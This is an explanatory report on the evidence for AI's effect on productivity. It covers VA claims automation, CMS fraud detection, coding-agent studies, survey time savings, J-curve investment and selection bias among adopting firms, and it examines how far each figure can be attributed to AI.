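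The tool works on the slow part of the process. Paul Shute, who used to run benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, that about 86% of the time a claim was pending went to collecting evidence, making sense of it and delivering a decision. Making the decision was one of the quickest steps. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, which helps veterans file claims, also attributes the delays almost entirely to gathering evidence and arranging medical examinations. Software can find a service record faster, but it can't make private doctors respond to requests for evidence.

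The difficulty is that 141 and 81 are calendar days, and a claim spends most of its calendar days waiting. A rule from the study of queues, known as Little's law, relates the wait to the length of the queue:

average wait ≈ claims in the queue ÷ claims completed per day

With 500,000 claims in the queue and 5,000 completed each day, a claim waits about 100 days. If the queue shrinks to 300,000, the wait falls to 60 days, even though each employee completes as many claims as before. This calculation is exact only when the queue is steady, but it is close enough to show the size of the effect.

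VA (2025) announced in June that it was on course to complete over 14% more claims that year than in its previous record year. If the queue had stayed the same length, 14% more completions would have cut the wait by about 12%. The wait fell by 42%, so most of the improvement came from a shorter queue, unless completions have since risen much further.

A queue shortens whenever an agency completes more claims than it receives. AI can help with that, but so can more staff, longer hours or the end of a surge in applications. VA had all of these. *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, Gallucci's statement to the same committee, describes how the PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, led to a surge in claims. The backlog of claims older than 125 days peaked at about 400,000 in January 2024 and has since dropped below 100,000. VA hired more people and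 required overtime to reduce it.

The choice of starting point also makes the improvement look larger. Gallucci, who directs the Veterans of Foreign Wars' Washington office, gives average waits of 378 days in fiscal 2013, 152 in 2024 and 121 in 2025. Waits were therefore already falling before January 2025, and some of the decline would probably have continued anyway. In 2025, VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz credited modernisation and automation with "at least some" of the improvement, according to Government Executive (2025), which seems about right. Completion times alone can't show how much. That would require data on claims completed per staff hour, including overtime, for similar claims with and without the tool.

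### Whether the faster decisions are good ones

Clearing claims faster is a smaller gain if more of the decisions are wrong. Devlin told the committee that accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that VA's accuracy by claim was only 83.31%. Both figures can be correct, because the 94% is the share of individual issues VA gets right, and a claim may contain several. If a claim has three issues and VA gets each right 94% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right about 83% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). The lower figure therefore doesn't show that quality has dropped, but it does mean that about one claim in six contains at least one error.

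Other evidence points towards more errors. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which a veteran asks VA to look at a decision again, has doubled since January 2025. The number could have doubled because VA is making more mistakes, making more decisions overall, or completing reviews more slowly. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports VA employees' complaints that an automated tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can lead to delayed or denied benefits. These employees see the tool's output every day, but they can't establish how often it goes wrong compared with a person doing the same search.

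VA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has more rigorously examined a different system, which handles claims from the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The system can approve a claim and send the letter with no human involved. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers an estimated 8,100 automated approvals between September 2023 and August 2024. At least 8,000 had a legal or procedural deficiency, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence, but most of the approvals were right in substance. At least 2% led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million.

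The system follows fixed rules that staff wrote, so it is weak evidence about machine learning. The review is more useful for showing that VA checked automated decisions against a less demanding list than the one it used for staff decisions. The easier list would make automation look more accurate than people even if both made errors equally often, so any comparison of automated and ordinary claims has to rule out this effect.

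### Money recovered from fraud

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health programmes for older and poorer Americans, receives four to five million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per investigator per day, far more than anyone could read. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* reports that CMS runs about 250 models a day to flag suspicious billing. According to the article, fraud prevention returned $14 for every dollar spent in fiscal 2024, and a "war room" where investigators, lawyers and the inspector general's staff work together on the riskiest cases saved nearly $2 billion in its first year.

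Of the federal cases, this is the one in which AI most plausibly does something staff could not do at all, but the figures don't isolate its contribution. The $14 is the average return per dollar on all spending to prevent fraud. Suppose CMS spent $100 million and recovered $1.4 billion, a return of 14 to 1. If investigators without AI would have recovered $1.3 billion, AI contributed $100 million. If they would have recovered only $500 million, it contributed $900 million. The missing comparison is the return before CMS used the models, or the return in a comparable programme that doesn't use them.

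The war room has a similar problem. CMS brought lawyers, investigators and auditors together and gave them the models' output, so the $2 billion is the result of the staff and the models together. Counting stopped payments as savings also requires judging that the agency would otherwise have paid them and that the claims were fraudulent. If some of the providers turn out to be honest, part of the money will have been delayed rather than saved.

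### Why so few agencies have results to show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that many agencies are too early in their use of generative AI to have results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 11 agencies whose uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Of those 282 uses, 159 were still in planning, purchase or development. The benefits the agencies listed were ones they expected. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policy, such as privacy rules, could delay adoption.

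Agencies are also slow to learn from what they buy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because none had a policy requiring it. All four agreed to change that. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* lists the six difficulties auditors heard about most, including testing and continuous evaluation, and pricing and overall cost. An agency needs to know what a tool costs to calculate the net gain from it, even if it has good figures on time saved.

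Staff cuts make the job harder. FedTech cites a GAO finding that the Internal Revenue Service lost 63 employees who had been working on AI. GAO also has work left to do. In its August 2026 strategy for its own use of AI, it promises measures of outputs and outcomes before a 2027 update (GAO, 2026).

Federal agencies that haven't reported gains may still have had them. The 89% of executives who reported no effect on productivity in the four-country survey had been asked about it, but nobody has put an equivalent question to all 41 agencies. The programmes with impressive figures were already keeping count for other reasons. VA has tracked how long claims take since well before it had these tools, and CMS has to account for every payment. An agency that writes regulations or advises ministers could have gained as much without having a measure that would show it.

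Measurement is therefore certainly concentrated in a few agencies, but it is unclear whether the gains are too. The federal cases don't settle this, because even the best of them mix AI with overtime, new staff or a reorganisation. The British trials come closer to showing what happens in an ordinary office. Their results resemble those of the company surveys, with many people saying they save time but little sign so far that their organisations produce more.

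## Why do faster tasks raise output in some organisations and not in others?

A faster task raises an organisation's output only if the other steps keep up. Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft its claim decisions in half the time, but a lawyer still has to approve each one. If she was already working at full capacity, the insurer settles no more claims than before and the drafts pile up. To benefit from the faster drafting, it has to hire a second lawyer, or rewrite its rules so that small claims no longer need her signature. The lawyer is a bottleneck, and working out the new rules is a complementary investment. The two explanations overlap, because much complementary investment goes into removing bottlenecks.

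### How far one faster step can go

Let s be the share of working time that a step takes, and suppose AI makes that step k times faster. A piece of work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − s) hours for everything AI didn't touch, plus s/k hours for the step it did. In the same working time, people can therefore do this many times as much as before:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If drafting takes 20% of the time and AI doubles its speed, the total speed-up is 1/(0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11, a gain of 11%. Even if AI made drafting instantaneous, the speed-up would be 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the insurer can't gain more than 25% from the drafting tool.

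The share s matters as much as the quality of the tool. Suppose two firms buy the same tool, which triples the speed of drafting. If drafting takes 10% of the time at one firm, its output can rise by 7%. If it takes 60% at the other, output can rise by 67%. Differences like these could explain why some industries gain more than others. They explain less of the variation between firms in the same industry doing similar work, which is the larger part of the unevenness. Those firms must also differ in what they have done about their slow steps.

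### Writing code and shipping software

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because every stage leaves a record. Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits, gather commits into a pull request for colleagues to check, and publish new versions called releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They estimate that three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone) together raised commits by up to 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

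The formula reproduces those figures if coding makes up about 36% of the work. Setting k = 2.8 and the total speed-up to 1.3 gives 1/1.3 = 1 − 0.643s, so s = 0.36. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

The 36% is only illustrative. Demirer and colleagues don't estimate how agents that work alone affected releases, so the 30% rise in releases excludes those agents, while the 180% rise in commits includes them. Without them, commits rose by about 140% and the share is about 40%. The formula also assumes that every release needs the same amount of code, but developers made nearly twice as many commits per release as before. The extra code may have gone into bigger releases, or into work that was never released.

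Demirer and colleagues use a model that allows for such a surplus. Each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with further effort, such as checking and assembling. If the incoming material grows by a factor of A and the effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on incoming material, so 1% more material yields about θ% more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material can make up for missing effort, which it hardly can when σ is close to zero. The values that best fit the effects of autocomplete are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3.

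Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code by 228%, so A = 3.28. The number of files developers changed should then grow by a factor of (0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54. Using each result as the input to the next stage gives the last column of the table.

| Stage | Measured effect of autocomplete | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% |
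| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose θ and σ to match these same measurements. The model is more useful for estimating what would happen if A became infinite, meaning that writing code took no effort. Releases would rise by 9.4%, compared with 9.1% for autocomplete. If the model is right, faster code-writing had already delivered nearly all the gains it could by itself when these developers started using autocomplete in 2022.

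Agents that work alongside the programmer raised releases by 20%, about twice what the model allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also speeding up later stages, such as assembling commits and pull requests. If so, output rises when AI speeds up the slow steps, and speeding up the fast ones further adds little. The 20% is an average across tools. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and hardly at all among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents, though the three tools may attract different kinds of programmer.

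After a release, somebody still has to use the software. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to roughly 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps collected in their first three months was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are poor, or customers have no more time to find and try new apps than before. A company can improve quality, but if customers' attention is the bottleneck, redesigning its own work won't help much. App store data also leave out the software that companies write for internal use, which is where many of the gains in other industries would have to come from.

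### A company that set out to double its output

One software company offers a nearly controlled case of how a bottleneck moves. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months, and the company paid for as much AI as they wanted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months.

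AI may account for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. It could come from better models, AI tools that the logs missed, or something unrelated, so AI's true effect is between 1.5 and 2.1 times.

The bottleneck moved to code review, where a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

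The share of changes with a human comment fell from 39% to 21% while the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, so the number with a human comment grew by a factor of about 0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39 = 1.7. Careful human review therefore grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. Nearly all the remaining growth came from changes that people approved without comment or never looked at.

Whether that made the company more productive depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Slower damage, such as code that nobody fully understands, wouldn't yet be visible in these records. He and colleagues also have no sales figures, so the doubling of pull requests doesn't show that the company produced twice as much of what customers pay for.

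The gains were also uneven inside the company. The quarter of developers who used AI most produced about three times as many pull requests after adopting it as before, while the lightest users gained nothing. Heavy users may have used AI more because they had more code to write, so the comparison doesn't show how much a light user would gain from using it more. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a company with decades of old software would gain less from the same tool than a young competitor, unless it first modernised its systems.

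Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same period, so the AI cost per pull request increased more than tenfold. The researchers consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because few companies combine unlimited AI budgets, many new repositories and a public target.

### Where the saved hours go

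Outside software, most evidence on speed comes from asking workers how much time they save. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports results from a March 2026 household survey. About 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70% of those had done so in the past week. Of those recent users, 25% said they had saved less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours, and 15% more than four. Another 10% said they had saved no time, and 3% said they had needed extra time.

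If we take the middle of each range, and six hours for "more than four", people who used AI in the past week saved about two hours each on average. Spread over all workers, including those who don't use AI, that is 0.55 × 0.70 × 2, or about 0.8 hours, which is 2% of a forty-hour week. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, gives a similar estimate for generative AI of 2.2% of all working hours in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The series draws on a separate survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

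If everybody turned that 2.2% into equally valuable work, national output would be about 2.2% higher than without AI, leaving aside improvements in quality. In trials, AI speeds up a task by 20–60%, but for most workers it still speeds up only a small part of the week. This makes the average gains of below 1% that executives report less puzzling. The remaining question is what happens to the hours people save.

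Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect most, among them accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they had put the time they saved into other job tasks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking a chatbot's output or writing rules for its use, compared with about 8% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote them. If someone spends an hour saved on drafting on checking drafts instead, the work may improve, but the office doesn't close more cases.

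The 2025 version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard) found that chatbot users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, but that only 3–7% of that gain reached their earnings. For someone earning $4,000 a month, the saved time is worth $112 and the pay rise is between $3 and $8. The 2026 version, which uses records to the end of 2024, finds no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who use chatbots every day or work at firms that invest in them.

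The Danish data can't show whether workplaces produced more, because the company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard stop in 2022. But employers who promoted chatbots did not cut recorded hours or their wage bills relative to other employers, so they did not turn the saved time into lower labour costs. If those employers gained, they must have gained through more output or better work.

### Investment that the accounts leave out

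A company may also be producing something that isn't counted as output, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). For example, a company with 100 workers, each producing one unit a year, adopts AI and moves five of them to redesigning how the others work. AI lets the remaining 95 produce 98 units instead of 95. The company now sells 98 units rather than 100, so its recorded output per worker falls by 2%, because the redesign isn't counted.

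The five workers have also written new procedures, trained colleagues and put the company's data in order, all of which the company will use for years, as it would a machine. If the company had bought a machine, statisticians would have counted it as investment. If we value the redesign at the five units those workers would otherwise have made, true output was 103 and productivity rose by 3%.

Now suppose the redesign works. The five go back to their old jobs the next year, and the 100 workers produce 108 units.

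| Year | Recorded output | Growth | Output counting the redesign at cost | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | | 100 | |
| During the redesign | 98 | −2% | 103 | +3% |
| After the redesign | 108 | +10% | 108 | +5% |

Recorded productivity first dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. The accounts understate productivity growth while the company builds the asset and overstate it afterwards, because they then include gains the company paid for earlier.

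Profit falls more sharply than output. If the company used to sell its 100 units for $100 million at a cost of $90 million, it made $10 million. During the redesign it pays the same wages but takes in $98 million, so its profit falls by a fifth before it pays for the AI. An executive there might well tell McKinsey that AI had added nothing to EBIT, even though the company was a year away from a large gain.

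This assumes that the redesign was worth the work put into it. If the new procedures are useless, the five workers produced nothing, true output was 98, and the company will go back to using AI without the redesign and produce about 103 units. In the first year, a company whose redesign will succeed and one whose redesign will fail have identical accounts. So a dip in productivity isn't evidence of a J-curve until a rise follows, and the 63% of McKinsey's respondents who attribute no profit to AI could include both kinds of company.

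### Tests of the J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tried to measure the missing assets for computer hardware and software. They estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in official figures after counting the intangible capital that companies had built around these technologies. They inferred the size of that capital from companies' market values. Investors may also value a company more highly because it has little competition or because they are too optimistic, so this method may overstate the capital.

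*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, offers a more direct test, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and accumulated more half-finished goods. The losses fell mostly on older businesses. Roughly a third of those businesses' losses came from giving up structured management practices, which suggests that reorganising work was part of the difficulty. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time.

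This is the best evidence so far of the J shape in AI. However, the later growth was measured among businesses that survived. If some early adopters lost so much that they closed, the survivors' growth overstates what a typical adopter could expect. The technology was also industrial AI built into production lines. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions disrupts much less of its work, so it may have a shallower dip and less to gain afterwards.

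The closest thing to a test for the chatbot era comes from Baslandze and colleagues, who found that finance executives perceived a productivity gain of close to 2% for 2025, while their answers on revenue and employment implied a gain of 0.6%. The researchers interpret the difference mainly as delay, with staff already working faster but sales yet to follow. The executives expected the implied gain to reach 1.8% in 2026, and in each of four broad sectors the gain they perceived for 2025 was close to the implied gain they expected for 2026.

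This fits a J-curve, but half of the comparison is a forecast, and forecasts of AI's effects have been poor. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of McKinsey's 2025 respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% of 2026 respondents said it had.

Bottlenecks would produce the same gap without any delay. If staff finish twice as many drafts and the drafts then wait for a lawyer, executives will perceive a gain, but sales won't rise next year either. Another result in the same survey also fits the delay explanation poorly. Firms that put a high priority on using AI investment to develop their workforce did no better in 2025 than other firms, and did not expect to do better in 2026. Training is one of the main complementary investments, though its benefits may take longer than 2026 to arrive.

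### What leading adopters do differently

Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's 92 high performers said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, against one-quarter of the other 1,429 respondents whose organisations use AI. PwC also finds redesign more common among its leading companies. Converting McKinsey's percentages into approximate numbers of respondents shows both the strength and the limits of this association.

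| | High performers | Other AI users | Share who are high performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally redesigned workflows | 68 | 357 | 16% |
| Did not | 24 | 1,072 | 2% |

Respondents whose organisations had redesigned their workflows were about seven times as likely to be high performers as those whose organisations had not. But about five in six of the respondents whose organisations had redesigned were not high performers. On these figures, an organisation that redesigns its workflows is still unlikely to become a high performer soon.

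The table doesn't show that redesign causes gains, even for the 68. A company that has already made money from AI can more easily afford to redesign its work, and has more reason to. The share of high performers reporting a fundamental redesign rose from 55% to nearly 75% in one year, while high performers stayed at about 6% of respondents. We would expect this pattern if success often came first, although the two surveys' respondents were not all the same. Well-run companies may also redesign their work and earn more regardless of what AI contributes. And because the same person reports both the redesign and the gains, someone convinced that AI has paid off may be more willing to call a change "fundamental".

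The effect of redesign is also hard to separate from the other things high performers do. They are twice as likely as others to say that their senior leaders are committed to AI and that the company has defined ways of measuring its effects. They are also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. PwC's "AI fitness" ranking has a further problem, because it is based partly on good management practices.

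Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison is narrower but better controlled. They compared Danish workers in the same occupation, of similar age and experience, whose employers took different approaches to chatbots. Among workers whose employer encouraged chatbot use, supplied its own chatbot and trained staff, 28% used one daily, compared with about 7% where the employer did none of these things. In the 2025 version, the benefits that workers reported, including time savings, were 10–40% greater where employers encouraged chatbot use, and this held after adjusting for the firm's age, size and productivity. Employers therefore seem able to raise use and reported time savings, but these data can't show whether output rises too.

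Executives and consultants tend to be more certain. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner of human-resources executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. Other guests thought companies might need to redesign entire workflows. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that almost every company in the world needs a substantive transformation. AlixPartners sells transformations, as do McKinsey and PwC, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

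Hornby says some banks hold back because they could be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer didn't want. A new workflow wouldn't remove that obstacle, so these banks will have to wait for better safeguards, an insurer willing to cover the risk, or a change in the law.

An experiment could settle the question of cause, which none of the surveys comes close to doing. A bank with 200 branches could give them all the same AI tools and redesign the work in 100 chosen at random. Comparing the two groups after two or three years would show what redesign adds, because chance rather than good management would have decided which branches got it. The Mumbai cotton-mill experiment that Syverson described shows that researchers can test management changes in real firms.

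### What would count against the investment explanation

The complementary-investment account is testable only if its supporters say in advance which firms should gain from AI and roughly when. Otherwise it fits any result, because they can attribute gains to investment that has paid off and a lack of gains to investment that is still under way.

This account predicts that, among similar firms, those that began redesigning their work in 2024 did worse in their first year or so than firms that changed nothing, but should by now be ahead of those that began in 2026. It also predicts that the executives' two answers will converge because sales catch up. Baslandze and colleagues' respondents gave forecasts for 2026 that imply a gain of 1.8%. If next year's answers again imply a gain near 0.6% while executives still perceive 2% or more, a one-year delay can't be the explanation, and bottlenecks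 become more likely.

McKinsey's figures allow a longer-term test. If even a third of the roughly 357 redesigners outside the high-performing group are in the temporary dip before their investments mature, about 120 more would eventually join the 92 current high performers, raising their share from 6% to about 14%. How long that should take is uncertain and matters a great deal for forecasts of automation. But if the share is still 6% several years from now, and redesign is much more common, it would be hard to argue that most firms are simply in the dip.

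If firms that never redesigned anything caught up as soon as a better AI model came out, that would also count against this account, because better technology would be removing the bottlenecks, with little help from patience or reorganisation. The evidence on this conflicts. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off under two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, and rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived in late 2025. Early users of autocomplete, where the underlying model did not change for months, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice.

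He and colleagues found the opposite. At their company, output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, and AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. That comparison is weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and a better model that helped everyone at once would not show up in it. The evidence that practice raises output is not strong either, because the average gain fell from 1.32 times after three months to 1.27 after six, then rose to 1.41 after nine. Demirer and colleagues' explanation seems somewhat more likely for the speed of individual programmers, though it depends heavily on the timing of one release.

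Neither study followed whole firms, which is necessary to test the role of complementary investment, such as redesigning work. Researchers could do this when a new AI model is released, because thousands of firms get it on the same day. If firms that had already redesigned their work then gain more than similar firms that had not, the redesign contributed gains that the technology could not produce alone. If both groups gain equally, redesign was probably not what set the leaders apart.

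## Were the companies that gain most already ahead?

A company that redesigns its work around AI probably had capable managers before it bought any AI, and might have outgrown its rivals without it. If stronger firms adopt AI sooner, anyone who compares adopters with other firms will credit AI with advantages the adopters already had.

This kind of selection can easily swamp the effect that researchers are looking for. Imagine a group of freight companies that would earn $200,000 per worker without AI, in an industry where the others earn $150,000. The stronger companies adopt AI, which raises their revenue per worker by 2%, to $204,000. The gap between adopters and the rest then has two parts:

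observed gap ($54,000) = effect of AI ($4,000) + head start ($50,000)

Adopters are 36% ahead of other firms, which is eighteen times the true effect of AI. Researchers have to estimate the $200,000 that adopters would have had without AI, because they can't observe it in companies that did adopt. Comparing growth rates instead of levels helps only if adopters and other firms would have grown at the same rate without AI.

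### Who takes up AI

Large firms are well ahead in adopting AI. According to the Census Bureau, 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, which implies that the average adopter has about twice as many employees as the average non-adopter. Kathryn Bonney and her Census Bureau colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI.

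In the same survey, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Firms that were doing better commercially used it in more functions and for more tasks. AI may have helped those firms do better, but thriving firms can also afford to try it in more departments.

Industries where more firms adopt AI will also have a larger share of leading adopters, even if AI works equally well everywhere. McKinsey classes 6% of AI users as high performers. If that rate held everywhere, leading adopters would make up about 3.3% of very large information, professional and financial firms (6% of 55%) but only 1.1% of all firms (6% of 18%). The share would be three times as high among the very large firms only because more of them had tried AI.

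Yotzov and colleagues matched their UK survey to company accounts and found that more productive, larger and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. This held when they considered all these traits together and compared firms within the same industry. Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI, though the faster growth could be either a cause or a result of using it. Executives at larger and higher-paying firms expected bigger productivity gains from AI over the next three years.

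The most detailed comparison comes from *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which links OpenAI's records of organisations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise, its workplace chatbot, to the financial accounts of US public companies. The table gives medians for 2024.

| | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other public companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million | 10.9 |
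| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million | 15.8 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million | 11.4 |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 | 6.9 |

Some of the customers' advantages clearly predated ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues added up each company's past spending on research and on selling, general and administrative costs, which include much of its spending on management, marketing and training. They gave older spending less weight and measured the totals in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's launch. A company with about 2.7 times as much accumulated administrative spending per employee was two percentage points more likely to become a customer in a given year, a large difference in a sample where only about 3% of companies are customers. When the researchers left out technology and other research-heavy industries, the estimate halved and was no longer distinguishable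 from zero. The link with research spending was smaller but survived.

Chatterji and two of the other researchers work for OpenAI, and the remaining two were its paid contractors. OpenAI benefits if people associate its product with successful companies, but the financial figures come from an outside database, and the researchers say their estimates don't show cause and effect. They also know only which companies buy ChatGPT Enterprise. Many companies in the comparison group may use a rival's AI, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than AI users and non-users are.

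Larger companies were more likely to buy the product, but among customers, the larger ones sent fewer messages per employee, and a smaller share of their staff used the chatbot each week. A big company may buy AI early and still use it little, so adoption patterns alone can't explain why a few adopters report large gains.

### Estimates that try to remove the head start

One remedy is to compare each adopter with a similar company that didn't adopt. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, did this for listed companies around the world, using transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. They counted a company as an adopter once its calls had shown it using or investing in AI for two quarters in a row. They then paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that had never met that test but were similar in size,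 profit margins, debt and recent growth. Adopters were larger by about half a standard deviation in (log) employment before the pairing, but the difference was close to zero afterwards.

Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the companies they were paired with. Since then it has grown about 1.6 points a year faster, with a 95% range from just below zero to about 3.3 points. If adopters had a hidden head start, they should have grown faster in both periods, so their slower growth before ChatGPT is some evidence that the pairing worked. Part of the recent gain reflects adopters' employment growing 0.7 points a year more slowly. A company that was already planning to cut staff might start talking about AI at the same time, and pairing companies on past accounts would not catch that.

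Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to avoid such hidden differences. Their data cover more than 12,000 firms, nearly all in the European Union, where 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones used AI or big-data analytics. They matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that had similar management practices, investment, innovation and outside finance. They used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's adoption. An Italian manufacturer may have adopted AI because of an unusually able director, but that director doesn't influence how many similar American manufacturers adopted it.

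The calculation works roughly like this. Suppose AI is more common among the American counterparts of group A than among those of group B, and 40% of the European firms in group A use AI, compared with 30% in group B. If output per worker is 0.4% higher in group A, and the extra adopters are the only reason, then those ten firms in every hundred must have gained an average of 0.4% / 0.10 = 4% each.

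Aldasoro and colleagues find that adoption raises labour productivity by 4% on average. The gain came from more capital per worker, with no fall in employment, and medium and large firms gained most. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the extra adopters are the only reason for the difference in productivity. The researchers matched firms partly on innovation and management, so the European firms whose American counterparts were keen adopters may themselves be better run, and would then be more productive even without AI. Adjusting for sector, country and the firms' finances removes some of this bias, but the method multiplies whatever remains. In the example, if better management accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.4% difference, the true effect is 2%, not 4%.

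The 4% estimate also seems too high for today's typical adopter because it is about ten times the average gain per adopter implied by the four-country survey, 0.42% over three years. Executives might underestimate AI's effect, and big-data systems built into a company's operations may do more than a chatbot subscription. Even so, some of the difference is probably due to a head start that the method didn't remove.

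Rice and Guerrini don't confirm that large firms gain more, either. They split the adopters into three groups by assets and found no clear effect on revenue per employee in any group. The estimate for the largest companies was slightly negative. But even the smallest third are listed companies, while the European survey includes firms with as few as ten employees.

### Start-ups in a lottery

Random assignment removes the head start by giving both groups about the same mix of strong and weak firms. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every start-up got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). One randomly chosen group also received case studies of how companies built around AI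 organise their work, while the other start-ups attended workshops on general business practice.

The start-ups with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They asked for 39.5% less outside investment and wanted no more staff.

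This is the clearest evidence that firms with the same AI tools can get different results even if they start out equally strong. Every firm had AI, though, so the experiment measured only the value of knowing where to use it. The size of the revenue effect is also uncertain. One start-up went from zero to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme, and if a few more like it ended up in one group of about 250 by chance, they could noticeably raise that group's average.

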